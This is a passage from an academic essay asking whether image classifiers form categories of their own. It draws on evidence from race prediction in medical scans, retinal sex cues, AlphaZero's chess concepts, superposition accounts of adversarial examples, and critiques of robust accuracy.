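| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size, without the X-ray | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |

The noise and blur tests used networks trained on clean X-rays, so part of the drop may be due to the pictures being unfamiliar. Networks trained on filtered X-rays did better. One filter removed the broad areas of light and dark and kept only fine detail. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that radiologists could not tell that some of these pictures were X-rays, but the networks still predicted race well from them. The opposite filter, which kept only the broad areas, made the predictions much worse only when it visibly ruined the picture.

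The cue was also spread across the X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues cut each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks on one square at a time. The squares in the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88, and the weakest square, at the bottom centre, gave 0.60. Removing any single square from the whole X-ray made almost no difference.

The category came from people, however strange the cue is. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and they used the race that patients reported for themselves. A chest X-ray could not establish a patient's race in this sense. The network learned how to separate the races from the patients' answers.

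Banerjee and colleagues also predicted race from networks that had never been given race labels. They took one network trained to detect disease and another trained to recognise individual patients, replaced the last layer of each, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. But the new layer learned from race labels, so it could have put together scattered cues that the original network never combined. The experiment shows that information about race was available inside these networks, but not that they grouped patients by race.

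### What the cues in the scans turned out to be

Later researchers have identified some of the cues, and many of them seem to come from how hospitals take X-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removed the physical structure. Models could still identify race from these counts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings used to take X-rays influence how models recognize race, and that correcting for these settings made models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of scans in words, also attributes race prediction largely to causes other than biology.

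*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used a generative model to find visible attributes linked to a classifier's answer. These included how overexposed an X-ray looked, how clearly the bones stood out, and how high the collarbones sat above the lungs. People can see all of these once someone points them out, but explaining them was harder. For example, high collarbones are typical of X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, so the expert panel expected a higher score for "Black", but the classifier gave a lower one.

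Hidden cues to race are stronger in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well between institutions. The networks seemed to be picking up other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

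These findings also matter for Buckner's question about artefacts, because a cue can be an artefact even when the category it indicates is not. A pattern caused by exposure settings is an artefact of the hospital's methods, but it is still a cue to a human category.

### Teaching doctors to see a hidden cue

Networks can also predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, although clinicians had not known of any difference between the sexes in such photographs. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network presented in 2018 reached an AUC of 0.97, and notes that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93, and an accuracy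 of 78.6 per cent on photographs from a separate source. The prediction is harder with ordinary patients, and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 on 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population.

Doctors could already measure some of the relevant differences between men's and women's retinas. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work with young adults, in which the women's retinas were brighter in green and blue. The women also had a more oval optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one artery ran closer to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A simple statistical model combining such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78. A review, *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics*, notes that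 the shape of the fovea also appeared crucial to the 2018 network.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to identify new retinal features that distinguish the sexes, then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63.

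These ophthalmologists had learned another sign of a category they already knew, rather than a new category. Their eyes were the same after training, so their initial failure was not due to the limits of human eyesight.

A similar experiment could test whether people can learn to use adversarial perturbations as cues. Veerabadran and colleagues found only a small bias, but the people they tested had no training. An experimenter could tell people after each choice whether they were right, then test them on new pictures. If they improved a great deal, the pattern would be a cue that people can learn, like the shape of the optic disc. If they did not, the changes might just be too faint for human eyes, so we could conclude little about categories.

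### Groupings learned without labels

A network trained on human labels can be expected to form human categories, so new categories are more likely to be found in networks trained without labels. Feather and colleagues found that these networks also treat pictures as alike when people do not, but those groupings were mostly specific to a single network and had no evident use.

Eye researchers have looked for useful groupings. In *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning*, Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues (2020) used 54,900 three-dimensional retinal scans from 1,094 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Their network was given the raw scans without any medical knowledge and produced candidates for new signs of the disease. *Deep learning–based clustering of OCT images for biomarker discovery*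 describes a similar system for the same disease, which used contrastive learning on scans from 3,456 adults. Its groups of similar scans are also only candidates until someone finds out what they mean.

People still had some influence on these groupings, as with the networks that Feather and colleagues tested. But no one decided in advance which scans belong together, so a grouping could be new to medicine.

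A new grouping might just be a mixture of known ones. If doctors could reproduce it by combining the patient's age with the thickness of the retina, the network would have told them nothing new. However, it would be too strict to reject every grouping that people can define in familiar terms. "Bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man", and it is still a category. Any set of pictures also has some definition in terms of pixel values, if only a very long list. A more practical test is whether the grouping, *g*, helps to predict some outcome, *o*, for people who already have all the known descriptions, *k*:

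$$P(o \mid g, k) \ne P(o \mid k) .$$

Suppose the network sorts patients of the same age and with the same known signs of disease into two groups, and 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other lose their central vision within two years. The grouping would contain information that age and the known signs do not. The grouping might still reflect the scanner, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other equipment.

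Even a grouping that passes might be only a new cue to a familiar category, in this case patients who will lose their vision. It is more plausible as a separate category if it predicts several things besides those doctors used to find it. This is partly why a disease is more than a symptom. A doctor who knows that someone has measles can infer much more about the cause, the likely course and the risk to other people than one who knows only that the person has a rash.

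### Concepts taught to chess grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that grandmasters did not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated them:

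$$\min_{v} \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T .$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and *T* is the length of the line. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* favours a direction that involves few activations, which is meant to keep irrelevant detail out of the concept.

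To find which of the resulting directions were useful, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. As a control, they also trained the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less.

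To check for novelty, they then recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both steps.

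Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero, so the novelty test compares the positions that arise in the two sets of games, not what the human players knew. This makes the test weaker than it sounds, because a grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely reach a position that calls for it.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the percentages Schut and colleagues report.

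| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the later puzzles may have been easier. The test also lacked the control that the team had used with the earlier version of AlphaZero. Without a group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, we cannot tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to how AlphaZero plays.

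The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. One concept combines improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's king. This weakness later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking such weaknesses is a familiar idea and consider the planned queen sacrifice the potentially new part. They also found that the overall concept was strongly related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which people had already named as concepts.

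AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it treats a familiar concept as relevant. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. If so, many of its concepts are new combinations of familiar ones, or new priorities among them. They could still count as categories of its own, since "bachelor" also combines simpler concepts, "unmarried" and "man", but they would be less alien than a category that no human terms could describe.

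AlphaZero is still the best of these examples of a network forming useful groupings that people did not supply, since people gave it only the rules and the aim of winning. But it gives little direct support to the claim that adversarial perturbations reveal new categories. The grandmasters could see every piece on the board, so they missed the plan rather than a difference between two positions.

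### When a cue is itself a category

The distinction between cues and categories may be less sharp than the dog example suggests. An oval optic disc is a cue to a patient's sex, but oval optic discs are also a category. To use a cue on new pictures, a model has to treat the pictures that contain it as alike in some respect. If a network responds consistently to a faint pattern in frog photographs, whatever label the pattern helps to predict, one could say that it has a category of pictures with that pattern, like the one the imaginary inhabitants of Erm had named.

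This argument is right that a cue can be a category. But if every consistent response counted as one, a network would have an enormous number of categories. For example, the score with random weights described earlier always divides pictures into high and low in the same way, but it measures nothing. The argument therefore needs a way to pick out the groupings that matter. One test, suggested by the comparison with measles, is whether the network uses the grouping for anything besides predicting the label it was trained on.

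Medical networks offer a possible example. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that best predict patients' demographics also show the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suspect that the models use demographic information as a shortcut in diagnosis. If so, a grouping by race or sex would affect the answer to a different question, whether a patient has a disease. However, the evidence is a correlation across models, and the groupings are human ones.

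One useful experiment on adversarial perturbations would start with a faint pattern that predicts "frog". Researchers could train new networks on the same photographs, some with labels unrelated to frogs, such as whether the background is dark, and some without labels. If the new networks no longer grouped pictures by the pattern, the original network probably learned it only as a cue to "frog". Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods gives some support for this, since non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learned without labels. But the comparison scored every network against human classes, so it could have missed groupings that cut across those classes.

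If the grouping survived the change of labels, researchers could strengthen the pattern inside the network and see which answers changed. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. Strengthening those concepts improved its choice of moves in puzzles that required them. If a faint pattern persisted without the label "frog" and helped a network answer new questions about unaltered photographs, it would be hard to explain as only a cue to frogs.

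## What happens inside the network when it responds

Researchers have to find out how a network stores a faint pattern before they can strengthen it. A perturbation that changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" might activate the same internal representation as a photograph of a gibbon. Alternatively, because networks store many representations in a limited space, it might make small changes to unrelated ones that add up to a false signal for "gibbon". From such a signal, researchers would learn how the network stores information, but little about which pictures it treats as the same kind.

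### Features as directions

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, mention a neuron in an image network that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars. Such neurons are easier to understand if the network represents each feature by a combination of neurons. The activations of a layer with 20 neurons are 20 numbers, which define a point in a 20-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" to mean a direction in this space that stands for some quantity, such as how furry an animal looks. One neuron can contribute to many such directions.

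Suppose each feature *i* has a direction *f_i* of length 1, and a picture contains an amount *a_i* of it. The layer's activations *h* are then the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its amount. To estimate the amount of a target feature *t*, the network measures how far *h* extends along *f_t*:

$$f_t \cdot h = a_t + \sum_{i \ne t} a_i\,(f_t \cdot f_i) .$$

This estimate is the target's readout. The overlap *f_t · f_i* is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. The sum on the right is interference, a false signal from other features whose directions overlap with the target's.

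A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. If the layer stores more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which calculates its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions.

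Superposition usually does little harm, because most features are absent from most pictures and add nothing to the sum. A network can also learn to ignore small readouts. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this works only while the total interference stays small. An adversary can choose many small changes that all push the same readout in the same direction, so that the interference adds up.

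### Why an adversary might leave the target alone

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and spreads them evenly, in what mathematicians call a tight frame. This means that the squared overlaps of the 100 features with any direction of length 1 add up to the same number. That number must be 5, because adding up the squared overlaps over 20 perpendicular directions gives the total squared length of the features, which is 100. For the target's own direction, therefore,

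$$\sum_{i} (f_t \cdot f_i)^2 = 5 .$$

The target's overlap with itself contributes 1, so the other 99 features contribute 4.

Now let an adversary change the amount of each feature by *δ_i*, with a total Euclidean norm of *e*. Spending the whole change on the target moves its readout by *e*. Spending it on the other 99 features moves the readout by

$$\sum_{i \ne t} \delta_i\,(f_t \cdot f_i) \;\le\; e\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne t} (f_t \cdot f_i)^2} \;=\; e\sqrt{4} \;=\; 2e .$$

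The limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the adversary reaches it by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. The adversary can therefore move the readout twice as far by changing the 99 other features as by changing the target itself. Each change is small, typically about a tenth of *e*, and the typical overlap is about 0.2. Random changes to the same features would usually move the readout by only about 0.2*e*.

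The example also shows that interference can be hard to recognise afterwards. In a tight frame of this kind, the sum of all 100 directions, each multiplied by its overlap with *f_t*, is 5*f_t*. Without the target, the sum is 4*f_t*. The best attack multiplies each overlap by *e*/2, so it moves the layer's activations by exactly 2*e* along *f_t*. Increasing the target feature itself by 2*e* would have the same result. The two altered inputs are model metamers at this layer, and every later layer would respond to them identically. An active "gibbon" direction therefore does not show that the picture contained any of the network's usual evidence for gibbons.

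This calculation assumes that the adversary can change each feature separately and that the layer only adds and multiplies. An adversary who changes pixels has less control, and real networks apply nonlinear steps between layers, so the factor of two is only an illustration.

### Changing superposition in a small network

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in networks of the same size as this example. Each network compressed 100 input numbers, one for each feature, into 20 hidden units and was trained to reconstruct all 100. The last step replaced negative results with zero. Earlier work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues had shown that such networks store more features when each one is present less often, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature was present from 100 per cent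 down to 10 per cent. They then searched for changes to the input that would spoil the reconstruction, limiting each change to 10 per cent of the average input's length.

The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the earlier study's method. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs. This arrangement is relatively safe because a feature gives its opposite a negative readout, which the last step sets to zero.

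However, changing how often features occur also changes the data each network is tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser data leaves fewer outputs for an attack to influence.

They also intervened in the other direction, by training networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. This adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters as well as how many there are.

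Gorton and Lewis estimate the number of stored features from the sum of the squared weights, reasoning that each learned feature has a length of about 1. But adversarial training could lower this sum by shortening every feature a little, without removing any. Telling whether features were removed or only shortened requires checking them individually.

### Which features adversarial training removes

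Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted dropped features in the same kind of network, treating a feature as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he examined.

He then built data in which he chose the non-robust features beforehand. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust, because a small perturbation could easily overwhelm them. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, ordinary training removed none, so the networks could store all 100.

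The sizes of the features and the attack nearly guaranteed this match. Elimadi set the attack budget at a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 1.3 when each feature is present a fifth of the time. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any of them, whereas a robust feature is at least 4.8 when present. Leaving out a non-robust feature also adds only 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a robust one, because it is 30 times fainter.

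These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in fragile patterns that are good evidence for a class, whereas Elimadi's faint numbers give no information about anything but themselves. The experiment shows that adversarial training can drop features because they are faint, but not that the useful patterns in photographs are faint in this sense.

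Elimadi adds that the dropped features interfered more with the others, but his method as printed cannot establish this. His matrix compares the 20 hidden units with one another, so it gives 20 values, but the claim requires one for each of the 100 features. Even with a corrected matrix, the result would be hard to interpret, because he rescales the weights before measuring interference, and a feature that the network has shrunk almost to nothing may have an accidental direction.

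If Elimadi's explanation is right, it weakens part of Gorton and Lewis's case that superposition causes vulnerability. Adversarial training would remove fragile features because they are fragile, leaving more room for the rest, so less superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Gorton and Lewis's experiments varying how often features occur would still support their case, but they could run these only in small artificial networks.

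### What autoencoders find in a real classifier

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each set of activations from only a few of them. Some of these directions match familiar classes. *SALVE* (2025) reports directions specific to single classes in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, an image network built on self-attention. One direction in the transformer responded to churches and another to English springer spaniels.

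Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. When limited to the same number of directions per reconstruction, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in these networks directly, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a real classifier more robust.

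They say they cannot think of another change that would lower the autoencoder's error. But adversarial training may make the activations vary along fewer dimensions. A few directions would then be enough to reconstruct them, even if the features were more crowded than before. Measuring how many dimensions each network's activations vary along would help settle this. It is also unclear which layers they examined, because the paper gives the layer widths of a ResNet-50.

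Their other test counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures, 128 for pictures altered by the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and 351 for pictures altered by a strong attack that proceeds in many small steps. The increase under the strong attack fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once, but the one-step method barely raised the count. A high count could also mean that the autoencoder needed many directions to describe activations unlike those it had learned from. Testing random noise of the same size would help show whether the increase is specific to attacks.

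### Predicting the side effects of an attack

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. If attacks exploit overlaps between directions, an attack that changes a model's answer from "truck" to "car" should also raise or lower the scores of other classes, by amounts that depend on those overlaps. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and added a narrow layer just before the class scores, where each class has a known direction. A narrower layer forces the ten directions to overlap more. They then compared the predicted and actual score changes for the eight classes that were neither the original nor the target.

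The table gives their results for four widths. Interference is the average size of the overlap between two class directions. The attack could change each input value by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Interference | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
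| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

With a very narrow layer, the overlaps predict the side effects well. But widening the layer cut interference to a fifth and left the network about as vulnerable. Of the pictures it classified correctly before the attack, about 20 per cent survived with two dimensions and about 15 per cent with ten. Over the same widening, accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that narrow layers do not simply make networks worse at everything. The steady vulnerability also suggests that overlap between class directions shapes an attack more than it determines whether the attack succeeds, though interference in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create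 vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

The evidence that it is enough comes from an artificial task in which the network identifies which of several groups of numbers has the largest total. The correct answer can be calculated exactly, even after an attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps.

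This task also shows that a storage effect can transfer between networks. When the input numbers varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the numbers rose and fell together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features alike and 98 per cent transferred, although the correct answer had not changed. Crawford and colleagues' method, which scores a perturbation by how other networks respond, could therefore misclassify such an attack as one that alters a feature of the data.

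The image classifiers also developed similar arrangements from different starting weights, probably because they confused the same classes. When Stevinson and colleagues instead started from a network trained on millions of other pictures, it made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. Shared interference between class directions may therefore explain less of the transfer between very accurate classifiers.

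### Following a perturbation through a larger model

In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues also followed perturbations through the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 49,152 directions for a layer of 768 dimensions. In each run, they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then ran the rest of the network. If the autoencoder's directions could not represent the perturbation, the replacement should have removed it and restored the right answer.

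Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from zero to only 1 or 2 per cent in the first three of the four reported layers, and to 11 per cent in the last. Accuracy on the original pictures stayed at 99 per cent in the first three layers and fell to 86 per cent in the last. The perturbation therefore seems to act through directions that the autoencoder also uses for ordinary pictures.

A large set of directions can be combined to describe even activations that no ordinary photograph produces. Each direction might be familiar even though the combination is not, as the interference account predicts. The experiment counted the active directions and measured how much they overlapped with those for the original pictures. To decide whether the active directions form a category, researchers would also have to check which ordinary photographs activate them.

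A network can also become more resistant to some changes without a clear difference in such directions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer further on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9 to as much as 75.3 per cent. The autoencoder features of sharp and blurred copies were about as similar as before the extra training. Attacks may behave differently because, unlike blur, they use computed perturbations.

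### Fragile parts of visible features

A perturbation could also activate a small part of a representation that people would recognise if they saw all of it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They describe these features as entangled with robust ones, unlike features that respond to unrelated artefacts in the dataset.

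To test this, they trained networks on perturbed and relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified pictures, which should contain only robust features. If the non-robust features were unrelated to visible ones, the networks should have been unable to classify these pictures.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random labels scored between 21 and 24 per cent on the four test sets made with robust networks, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A network trained with consistently shifted labels scored 11 to 14 per cent. These lower scores are only slightly above chance, but they are more informative because faint traces of visible features cannot explain them. With shifted labels, a network with no entangled features should score below 10 per cent. On larger photographs in nine groups,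 the corresponding scores were about 22 to 24 per cent. Springer and colleagues give chance as 11 per cent, which would be too low if the groups are as unequal in size as those of Ilyas and colleagues.

The robustifying procedure may also leave some non-robust features behind, so some of the successes may come from patterns unrelated to noses or whiskers. However, Crawford and colleagues later suggested, from different evidence, that a robust feature can consist of many smaller, fragile ones, which is close to what Springer and colleagues propose.

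Springer and colleagues also found that networks share more of their robust features than of their non-robust ones. An ordinary network classified 79.9 per cent of pictures correctly when the procedure used a slightly robust network, but only 58.3 per cent when it used another ordinary network. Targeted perturbations also transferred much better when they were computed on a slightly robust network than on an ordinary one.

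If a perturbation towards "dog" works by adding a trace of nose texture, it activates part of what the network normally uses to recognise dogs. The network would then be applying a human category on too little evidence, which differs both from having a category of its own and from a storage failure.

### When a changed input explains an answer

Researchers might hope that an adversarial example itself reveals which representation the network used, since it shows a change that was enough to alter the answer. Browne and Swift compare this with a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have had to be different for a decision to change. A bank might tell a customer that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed if her income had been £45,000. Both come from the same calculation:

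$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' .$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the new input, *d* measures the distance between them, and *y′* is the other answer. In the loan example, *x* is a list of facts about the customer, and in an adversarial example it is a list of pixel values. The customer learns something from the result, but a person learns nothing from seeing that thousands of pixels each changed by one level.

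The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues had suggested two reasons for the difference. The first was that adversarial methods usually change too many inputs. Browne and Swift answer that changing a single pixel can fool a network, and that such a change explains nothing either. The second was that adversarial pictures do not belong to any possible world. But people can print and photograph such pictures, and the photographs sometimes still fool the network.

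Browne and Swift conclude that the difference comes from what the inputs mean to people. People recognize income as a reason for refusing a loan, but not the redness of one pixel as a reason for calling something a building. They suggest explaining image networks by describing the change in terms of internal features. In their invented example, a network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active.

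Superposition complicates this proposal. The hubcap neuron might become more active because the picture contains something like a hubcap, or because many unrelated features interfere with it. Reporting that the neuron became more active wouldn't distinguish these cases, so an explanation would have to trace the change back to earlier layers.

Their standard also ties meaning to human concepts, so a feature that consistently picked out pictures people have no word for would not count as meaningful. This standard is too strict for deciding whether a network has categories of its own. People can learn what an unfamiliar feature responds to, as the ophthalmologists did with new signs in the retina, and then use the feature in an explanation.

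### Telling a category from a storage effect

To find out what happened in the panda example, researchers could record which features change at each layer under many perturbations towards "gibbon", and then look for ordinary photographs that activate the same features. The final layers are a poor place to start, because a false signal there can look exactly like a real one.

Interference would be the likely explanation if, in the earlier layers, the perturbations made small changes to many features unrelated to gibbons, each in proportion to the feature's overlap with the network's "gibbon" direction. Researchers could test this by retraining the network to keep that direction perpendicular to the others. If the earlier changes no longer affected the answer, the way the network stored features would have been responsible. Stevinson and colleagues did something similar in their artificial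 task and found that when they kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

If the perturbations and real gibbons activated the same few features in the early layers, the network would instead be using its ordinary evidence for a human category. Suppressing those features should then make the network less likely to answer "gibbon" for both kinds of image.

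If the network has a category of its own, a single feature should respond to the whole grouping described earlier, which includes perturbed buses and some unaltered photographs but not real gibbons. Suppressing that feature should change how the network responds to every picture in the grouping. The grouping should also persist when the network has more room to store its features, since it might otherwise result only from crowding. A second, separately trained autoencoder should find the same feature, because the first might have created it by how it divides up the activations.

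## Testing models against classes that people define

Researchers usually judge an image classifier by how often its labels match the ones people have already given the same pictures, without examining its internal features. If a network had a category of its own, this method would record it only as a set of mistakes. The usual test for small changes can also miss disagreements with people, because it assumes how people would label the changed pictures and experimenters rarely check that assumption.

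### What robust accuracy takes for granted

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big] .$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is a test picture and *y* is the label that people gave it. The picture counts as wrong if the classifier fails anywhere within the budget.

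Nobody can check every altered copy of a picture, so experimenters attack the network and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. Many use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A stronger attack might succeed where these fail, so the result is an upper limit on robust accuracy. For some networks, researchers can prove that no allowed change alters the network's correct answer on a certain share of pictures. That share, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

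In the formula, the picture changes but *y* does not, so anyone who uses it assumes that people would give every picture within the budget the same label as the original. This assumption is safe for a change of one level out of 255 but becomes less safe as the budget grows.

The assumption must fail if two pictures with different labels lie close enough together. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by no more than 2ε. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both, so a classifier that kept each original's label for every picture within ε would have to call the halfway picture both a cat and a dog. People cannot give it both labels either, so they would label it differently from at least one of the originals.

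In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pair of pictures with different labels in each of four common collections. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture |
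|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, no two pictures with different labels were within twice the usual budget of each other. But some experiments on handwritten digits use much larger budgets, such as 0.4. Twice that is 0.8, which is more than the 0.737 between the closest two training digits with different labels, so the assumption fails for at least one of those two digits.

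Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfect score is possible when the classes are far enough apart. Their classifier gives each picture the label of the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a picture moved by *r* is still within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other, so its label need not change. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, and that current training methods cause the usual loss of accuracy.

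However, their measurements cover only the pictures in each collection. Someone could redraw a "3" within the budget until people read it as a "5". The new picture is not in the collection, and the classifier in the proof would still label it a "3". The classifier would get a perfect robustness score even though its label differs from what people read.

### Ignoring changes that matter to people

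Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made pictures of this kind for *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They started with 100 handwritten digits. For each one, a program found the most similar digit of another class in the training set, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look as much like it as the limit on the size of the change allowed. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. The team counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of people agreed on a new label.

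| How the digits were altered | Share that people relabelled (%) |
|---|---|
| Not altered | 0 |
| A small number of pixels, by program | 55 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88 |

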